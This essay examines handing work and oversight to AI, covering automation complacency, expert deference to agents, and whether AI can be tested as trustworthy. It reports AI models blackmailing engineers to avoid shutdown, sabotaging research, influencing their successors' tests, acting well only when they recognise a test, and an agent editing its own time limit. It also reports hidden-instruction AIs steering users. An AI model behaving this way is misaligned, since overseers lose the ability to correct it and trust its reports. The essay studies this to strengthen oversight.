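If flaws arise at a rate (a) of 5% per generation and independent testers find half of them (r = 50%), about 9% of models are flawed in the long run. If a flawed AI can influence its successor's tests and r falls to 5%, that share climbs towards 50%, reaching about 33% after ten generations. Flaws arise equally often in both cases, so the difference comes from the testing. A company that hands over most of its research could therefore still avoid much of the danger by keeping the tests, and the machines that run them, out of the AI agents' reach.

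Human reviewers would struggle to contain a cycle once it began. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 transcripts a week, people would need 100 weeks to read them all. The company would presumably review faster in an emergency, but the agents could keep working in the meantime.

Of these mechanisms, only the misalignment cycle needs a misaligned AI. Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI follows instructions, and a coup by an openly obedient AI workforce depends on that obedience. (An AI with a secret loyalty betrays its company but still serves the person who planted the loyalty.) A reliable method of making AI do what its developers intend would therefore stop the cycle but do almost nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment. It could even make a coup easier, unless developers also gave AI reasons to refuse.

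### Pacing, pausing and banning

The milder proposals would slow AI down without stopping it. In June 2026 Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with "a gas pedal" and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). By November the statement had 1,386 signatures.

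The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the petition asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi defends this modest aim, arguing that if governments and companies wait for an emergency, it will be too late to develop these methods, or they will have to use much worse ones.

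In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress now. He had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them taught researchers little about the dangers. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He considered the matter urgent because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies.

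His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access to check its safety practices and training process. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from governments because some agreements between competitors might otherwise be unlawful. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

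Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. The White House had backed similar steps for the whole industry and was setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but there were still no common limits on progress. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development.

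Outside reviewers can also have less access than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR had planned to check how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but the check was dropped partway through the assessment. They also mention two bills from July 2026 that would create emergency powers over AI. The FRONTIER Act would give such powers to the US commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the homeland security secretary. Neither had become law by November.

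In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It had not become law by early December. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which brings his position close to Amodei's speed limits.

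Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would refuse the handover outright. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what the systems end up wanting. They expect that a superintelligence would pursue odd aims of its own, that people would not survive this, and that nobody would get a second attempt. They want an international treaty banning the development of more powerful general AI, enforced by military strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. No country had signed such a treaty by December 2026. If they are right, better human oversight would not make the handover safe, because the AI could outwit its overseers. Their argument gives no reason to stop using an AI that reads scans in a clinic, since it poses no such danger.

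Most of these proposals limit how capable AI becomes, and only some limit what people hand over to it. Under a freeze on new models, a company could still let existing agents approve its code, and a government could still replace officials with them. Gradual disempowerment could then continue, though more slowly. Speed limits on recursive self-improvement would limit the handover more directly by restricting how much AI may take part in building its successors.

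### Who would set the pace

Critics of the industry distrust the AI executives who call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow. A uniform slowdown could protect its lead. Karpf also questions whether an industry should police itself at all, and notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both welcomed Amodei's plan.

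Amodei partly answers this by asking for outside evaluators and legislation. He could be right about the danger whatever his motives, but they matter for details such as which measure of progress a limit would use, because a measure can favour one company's methods over another's. That is a good reason for somebody without shares in an AI company to choose the measure.

### The deaths that delay would cause

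Opponents of a slowdown argue that if AI would drive more safely, find more cancers or discover new medicines, then every year of delay causes deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei takes this argument seriously. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Human extinction would kill so many people that avoiding it can justify a long delay, if the delay really reduces the risk. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. Even if faster AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, counting only people now alive, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.015 percentage points (1.2 million out of 8.2 billion). If AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year from every cause, the threshold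 would still be only about 0.7 points.

But the comparison assumes that companies and governments would use the year well. The deaths from delay are also much more certain than the reduction in risk, for which nobody has a reliable estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million has no reason to accept any delay on these grounds. Gradual disempowerment might leave people alive but powerless, which is harder to weigh against deaths from delay.

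A slowdown could avoid much of this harm by letting hospitals and robotaxi companies go on using narrow systems with measured safety records while AI companies slow their work on more capable general ones. Patients whose cures depend on the more capable AI would benefit less from this approach.

### Rivals and inspectors

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both break it. For example, two AI companies might each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company gets one point more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

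Inspections and fines can make slowing down the better choice. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p and impose a fine F, this happens once p × F is greater than 1. If they catch half the cheats, for example, the fine must be above 2. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as essential to any agreement because without them p is close to zero.

Governments are harder to inspect and to fine. Amodei calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem. If some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. Supporters of a treaty can reply that China's leaders also have reasons to fear an AI they can't control, or one built by a rival. That gives both sides a motive to agree,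 but each would still want proof that the other was complying.

Large training runs are fairly visible because they need enormous numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. More efficient methods make them easier to hide. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 12,500 in two years. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore restrict research into such methods too, and would require international monitoring of anyone with more than a handful of advanced chips. Those measures would solve the problem but have a serious drawback, since governments would be policing scientific papers and fairly small computers.

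Limits on the handover itself would be even harder to verify. An inspector can count chips, but can't easily tell whether the official who signs an AI's recommendation has thought about it.

### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would drift into disempowerment without resisting. He objects that such scenarios include every feedback that makes things worse but leave out the opposition that would slow them down. People form movements, governments change course, and countries adopt technology at different speeds. The expectation of very powerful AI could also cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrived.

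Some past cases support him. In August 2020, after the government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had given. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of them. Students protested, and the government returned to the teachers' grades four days after announcing the results. Australia was much slower to abandon Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from people on welfare. The scheme ran from 2016 until 2019, when the government conceded in court that it was unlawful.

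Kulveit and colleagues list ways to resist the process and don't claim it is inevitable, but they worry that resistance depends on the influence people are losing. England could reverse its decision within days because teachers' grades already existed and ministers wanted parents' votes. If AI had been assessing pupils for 20 years, there might have been no other grades to use. Jedlička's objection therefore counts strongly against the idea that people will give up control without objecting, but much less against the worry that they may object too late.

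## Whether people can stay alert, skilled and independent

A human check doesn't protect anyone if the checker has stopped paying attention, has forgotten how to do the work, or simply repeats what the AI suggested. People who want humans to keep the final decision, or to supervise AI with the help of other AI, need checkers who stay alert, skilled and independent. Supporters of the handover doubt that checkers will stay that way for long once an AI is usually right.

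### An old problem in automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about plant operators and pilots, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But a failure usually means that conditions are unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before, after months of less practice. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment, and someone who has only been watching dials takes time to work that out.

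Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. A company installs the computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and faster, so the operator can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks reasonable. A good control system may also compensate for a slow leak until it no longer can, leaving the operator with a plant that is already close to failing.

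Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems, whose operators rarely step in, may need the most spending on operator training. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant are misleadingly good, because they learned the job by hand. If she was right, a hospital that tests an AI with today's radiologists learns little about how well radiologists who trained alongside AI will check its work in 2045.

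### Attention and takeover in aircraft and cars

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

People are worse at noticing an automatic system's failures when its reliability is constant. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a fault. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability noticed about four-fifths. People did much better when the gauges were their only job, so the risk is greater for a checker with other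 work.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but one pilot had pulled the nose up and the aircraft was stalling. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never realised it was stalling. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators found that the pilots at the controls had never practised flying by hand at high altitude.

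Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still flew mostly well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew did worse at these mental tasks. This is discouraging for human oversight of AI, which is almost entirely mental work.

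Drivers also need time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that people in a simulator took between 2 and 26 seconds to take control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. At 110 km/h, a car travels nearly 800 metres in 26 seconds. Drivers react faster in an emergency, but someone who has just taken the wheel may not yet know where the other cars are.

A scan can wait until the radiologist is ready, so having to take over suddenly matters much less in a clinic than in a car. The findings about attention and fading skill are more relevant in the clinic.

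### Radiologists who overrule the AI less often

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is the largest recent study of how doctors' habits change. It followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, after a hospital system introduced AI. The software moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue, with an alert and a heat map of the suspicious area. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the share levelled off. When the software found no clot, they disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

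The radiologists may have become less careful, or they may have learned how good the software was. Suppose it flags 1,000 suspected clots a year, and radiologists reject 300 in the first year and 120 in the second. If 120 are false alarms each year, the radiologists dismissed at least 180 real clots in the first year and have since improved. If 300 are false alarms, the radiologists now accept at least 180 of them, and patients take blood thinners for clots they don't have. The rejection rates are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the radiologists now trust the software too much or the right amount.

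Other records from the hospital don't settle it either. Patients' death rates barely changed, which is evidence against a disaster but doesn't rule out a modest harm. Only 3.8% of patients had a repeat scan within 30 days, and if it showed no clot, treatment might have dissolved a real one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Those who did so for 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of its positive findings. Those who did so for 8% and those who did so for 45% both agreed with 81%, although some of them were presumably ignoring the software and others were examining it closely.

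Researchers can learn more by choosing the AI's answers themselves. In a 2023 experiment, radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites this result as evidence that AI suggestions weaken people's judgement. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

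A poor aid can harm the performance of skilled readers more than that of less skilled ones. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers examined mammograms with and without older detection software. The six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software.

People can also trust AI too little. In an experiment that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues discuss, 227 radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. So the 30% rejection rate in the first year may have been too high, and some of the later drop may have been an improvement.

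### Skill after months of AI help

The best-known warning about deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

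Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so they may have differed. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. In that period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still a lower rate than unaided doctors had achieved in the earlier period. The AI may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost, or differences in patients and workload may explain the drop. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI for several months and then tested everyone without it would show much more clearly whether using AI weakens doctors' skills.

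*The Institutional Window* models how much practice would preserve a skill. Workers learn from handling the AI's failures and lose skill on the cases they leave to it. Write π for the AI's failure rate, φ for how much each failure teaches and γ for how fast skill fades. To keep their skill, workers must engage fully with at least this share of cases:

γ / (φπ + γ)

Suppose γ is one-twentieth of φ. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, workers have to engage fully with a third of all cases. That share rises to 83% if the AI fails in 1% of cases, and to 98% if it fails in 0.1%. The paper concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying it.

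This bleak result assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper finds that if people also learn from checking correct answers, a better AI still calls for more practice unless those answers teach as much as failures do. But the extra practice needed can be tiny. If a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure, workers in this example must engage with about 8% of cases when the AI fails in a tenth of them, and 9% when it fails in one in 1,000. A clinic could manage that easily. How much people learn from ordinary cases is therefore worth measuring before giving up on human skill.

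### Watching agents work

Agents are harder to check than scans because a person has to follow a long series of actions as well as judge a result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, people working with the agent failed one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed this, although the browser showed only two.

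The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not clearly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than without it. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the result suggests that a clear account of an agent's work can make a wrong answer more convincing.

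Programmers take similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save time and usually work. Agents also ask for permission so often that some users stop reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues think this could also harm later agents. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that leave out awkward details. This is plausible, but they present no experiment that demonstrates it.

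Passi and Singh, who have been observing a computational biology laboratory, point out that users let an agent decide how to pursue a goal as well as carry out the work. They cite an early test of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A scientist who saw only the finished result would not know about this. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent, as the volunteers in the 1993 flight simulator did.

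### What careful checking costs

Even an alert and skilled checker needs a reason to keep checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that giving checkers that reason gets more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

In its simplest form, a company pays a checker a bonus, B, whenever a case turns out well. Checking costs the checker k in time and effort, and the AI errs at rate e. A checker who approves everything still gets the bonus with probability 1 − e. A checker who looks carefully and catches every error always gets it, but bears the cost k. Checking is worthwhile for them only if B − k is at least (1 − e)B, which means that:

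B ≥ k / e

If k is $5, the bonus must be at least $50 per case when the AI errs 10% of the time, and $5,000 when it errs 0.1% of the time. The company pays the bonus on nearly every case because nearly every case turns out well.

Suppose each missed error costs the company $20,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check costs $5 of effort and prevents an average loss of $20, so it is worthwhile. But no company would pay a $5,000 bonus to prevent a $20 loss. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an organisation in this position might rationally delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the results, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

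The bonus is so expensive because it mostly rewards checkers for the AI's good work. A company could instead pay only for errors checkers catch. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would still have to offer $5,000 per catch, but it would pay that once in 1,000 cases, or $5 a case on average. Someone would have to confirm each catch, since checkers would have a strong reason to report errors that weren't there. Checkers might also go months without a reward, unless the company planted known errors for them to find.

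Knowledge at Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 10,000 cases and marks 200 cases as doubtful, including eight of the ten errors. The error rate in those 200 is 4%, so a bonus of $125 is enough to make checking them worthwhile, though people would still miss the other two errors.

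Many checkers have other reasons to be careful. Pilots risk their own lives as well as their passengers', and a negligent doctor can lose a licence. Still, the researchers at Wharton doubt that professional norms alone can keep people attentive when an AI rarely fails. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement was likely to add most. The bonuses improved the combined results of people and AI, but made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks.

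### When the AI influences the person who approves

A checker may work hard and still adopt the AI's opinion. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this at Anthropic in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, with 50 professionals trained to work out causes from data. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to assess whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

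Along the way, they made four technical choices, each between two defensible options, such as whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight. For each choice, and for the recommendation itself, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, leave the data intact and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

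On the technical choices, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is the rate we would see if they followed the agent on 72% of the choices and made the rest without regard to it. When the agent argued against a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

The agent's view of the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can therefore largely determine a conclusion by influencing the steps leading to it, even if the person makes the last decision alone.

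The analysts' explanations mostly concealed this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but nobody suspected the coin flips. Experts behaved like this before AI. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which estate agents valued homes after seeing altered asking prices. The prices swayed them as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it and most of the estate agents denied it.

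Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad argument. The analysts knew the methods but were not familiar with the farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The agent had been told to take a side, which may have made it more persuasive than usual. The researchers registered their plan for analysing the results only after 17 participants had started.

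However, agents favor some options even without such instructions. KIberblick reports that when the researchers did not assign the agent a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts used this agent, their agreement could look like independent confirmation even though it came largely from one model.

AI advisers with hidden aims can also move people towards worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for a purchase or a personal problem before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AIs had secret instructions to promote an inferior option. These AIs shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems, yet at least three-quarters of the people they advised called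 them helpful.

People may even approve something they didn't ask for. In one condition of an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI replaced a cancellation letter with one that only requested a suspension. Of 60 participants, 45 sent the AI's version, seven sent a real cancellation and eight sent nothing. About as many people sent a letter as when the AI cooperated, so a manager who counted completed tasks would not have noticed a problem. Participants were asked about their final intentions only after sending the letters, so some may have noticed the change and accepted it.

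AI's influence can also be useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that ordinary AI advice drew people away from their first leanings and slightly improved their accuracy on questions with right answers. A good checker has to be open to changing their mind, but the influence becomes a problem when an organisation counts the checker's approval as an independent second opinion.

### Remedies and how well they work

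Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy, some for the companies that develop agents and others for the organisations that use them.

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction before approval | Record a view before seeing the agent's; answer "what evidence would change your mind?" |
| Better-chosen decisions | Review related changes together; leave routine checks to software |
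| Measuring the checkers | Track review times and disagreements; plant known errors |
| Training and practice | Regularly do the work without AI; learn to notice fading attention |
| Breaks and rotation | Limit long sessions; alternate between work with and without AI |
| Roles and rewards | Separate the checker from anyone who benefits from approval; drop targets for volume |

Researchers have tested several of these remedies separately. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they disliked the designs that helped most. Companies may therefore avoid such designs to keep customers happy.

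Recording a view first may not be enough for experts either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion scored no higher than those who saw it first, and the AI often copied their diagnoses. An organisation that wants two separate opinions should probably keep the person and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have finished. That would have changed the Anthropic trial considerably, since on 77% of the choices the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position.

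Some evidence also supports returning people to manual work. In a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers took over monitoring the engine gauges for ten minutes partway through and afterwards noticed more of the automatic system's failures. The experiment measured attention within a few sessions, so it can't show how much practice would preserve a radiologist's skill over several years.

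Warning people about biased AI often fails to protect them from it. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people whose writing software suggested biased text about subjects such as the death penalty. Their opinions moved towards the bias, even when researchers warned them beforehand or explained the bias afterwards. Professional checkers might respond better to training, but employers shouldn't rely on a notice telling checkers to be careful.

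Two of the measurements are new proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing carefully. If a company judged reviewers by the time they spent on each case, for example, some would leave the screen open and do something else.

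Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several remedies together, though they don't test the combination. They favour breaks, rotation and planted errors partly because these don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The flight simulator suggests that adaptation can itself be a problem, because volunteers adapted to a steady machine by watching it less. This was sensible most of the time but left them unprepared for its failures.

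## Whether an AI can be shown trustworthy before it gets the job

If people could establish in advance that an AI was safe without human monitoring, it would matter much less whether they stayed alert. Holders of the five views disagree about whether anyone can establish this. Those who would hand over monitoring based on measured results think a long, clean record is enough, while those who would refuse think today's tests can't rule out the worst failures, however long the record.

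Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to order drugs without a doctor's approval. A few thousand past cases can show that the agent picks the right drug for ordinary patients. The hospital also needs to know that the agent will almost never order a fatal dose, even for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses. Showing this takes far more cases because the failure is so rare. Finally, the hospital needs to know that the agent will keep acting in the patients' interest when nobody is checking. Supervised cases are weak evidence of this, since somebody was checking in all of them.

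### How many clean trials are enough

For rare failures, testers can use the rule of three, the shortcut behind the 0.6% limit for Utah's 500 patients. If an AI fails in a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies:

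(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the one-in-a-million claim takes about 4.7 million trials instead.

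In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years.

Not every job needs such a long record. If the people now doing a job fail once in 1,000 cases, 3,000 clean trials are enough to show that the AI is probably no worse. The number of trials needed also depends on the stakes. If leaving the AI alone saves B per case and a failure costs L, the handover is worth it when the failure rate is below B/L, which takes about 3L/B clean trials to show. If skipping a doctor's check saves $10 and a bad acne prescription costs $2,000, 600 clean cases would be enough, which is close to the 500 patients in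 Utah's pilot. An AI that controls a power grid would need 30 million clean trials if leaving it alone saves $100 per decision but a failure could cause a $1 billion blackout.

AI companies could run that many trials. Three million trials of ten hours each would take 30 million hours, which the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had at work in August 2026 could finish in six weeks. But somebody has to check the records for failures. At ten minutes a record, that would keep about 280 people busy for a year, so the company would probably leave most of the checking to other AI.

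### When the trials don't resemble the job

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the job. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a certain kidney disease. Among 3 million clean trials, about 300 involve that disease, so the tester can say only that the agent fails fewer than 1% of these patients. This hardly matters while the disease is rare. But if the hospital opens a kidney clinic and one patient in ten has the disease, the agent could fail up to one patient in 1,000, which is a thousand times the limit that the 3 million trials seemed to set.

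The AI changes over time, as the patients do, because developers replace their models every few months. Strictly speaking, a new version starts with no track record. A hospital might reasonably count some of the old version's record after a small update, but there is no agreed way to decide how much.

A worse problem arises if the agent can tell a test from real use. Suppose it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Of the 3 million clean trials, only 30,000 then show how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real. The tester can rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, which is a hundred times weaker than the claim they wanted to make. If r is the share of tests that the agent recognises, the limit becomes:

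3 / (n(1 − r))

As r approaches 100%, the trials show nothing about unsupervised behaviour, and the tester usually doesn't know what r is.

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025, when the rate of misbehaviour in its alignment tests fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this was because the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then altered the model's internal activity while it ran to make it less inclined to treat a scenario as a test, and some of the misbehaviour came back.

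Testers may find it harder to notice when newer models recognize a test. They have relied partly on a model's written reasoning, where it may remark that a scenario looks artificial. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

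Even a deliberately misaligned model can pass, as "Hacker-Opus" did in a case Pistillo and colleagues cite. However, a January 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that audits before release can catch an overt saboteur, which is easier to detect than one that tries to look innocent. Redwood Research's criteria for deferring to AI still depend on somebody solving this problem.

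### Whether good aims carry over to new situations

Nobody can test every situation, so people also have to rely on training that carries over to situations it didn't include. The most encouraging evidence is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). When researchers put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

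The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

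Training that looked quite unlike the test worked better. In one set of training conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did best on a broader audit. Learning to advise people in a chat improved how the model behaved when it acted by itself with tools. In another experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits lasted through later training.

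Nineteen per cent is still nearly one in five. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on smaller models, and they say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Anthropic has used these methods on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, so later models that attacked real organisations were presumably trained with them.

Seven months after that study, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI researchers reported a similar result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI, and the choice made no substantial difference to its scores on realistic chat and agent tests.

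Other results fall in between. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents found fixes for ten measurable faults, and these fixes also worked in long behavioural audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. So even a developer who knows exactly which good behaviour a model was trained on may not know what it learned from that training.

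I think these findings are compatible. Alignment training sometimes carries over to situations very different from those it covered, but developers can't yet predict when it will. A hospital manager would need to know whether it had done so for the particular model and job, and success with another model doesn't establish that.

### What testing missed in 2026

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. Over the following year, AI companies discovered that their agents had interfered with real organisations in ways the companies had not expected from earlier tests.

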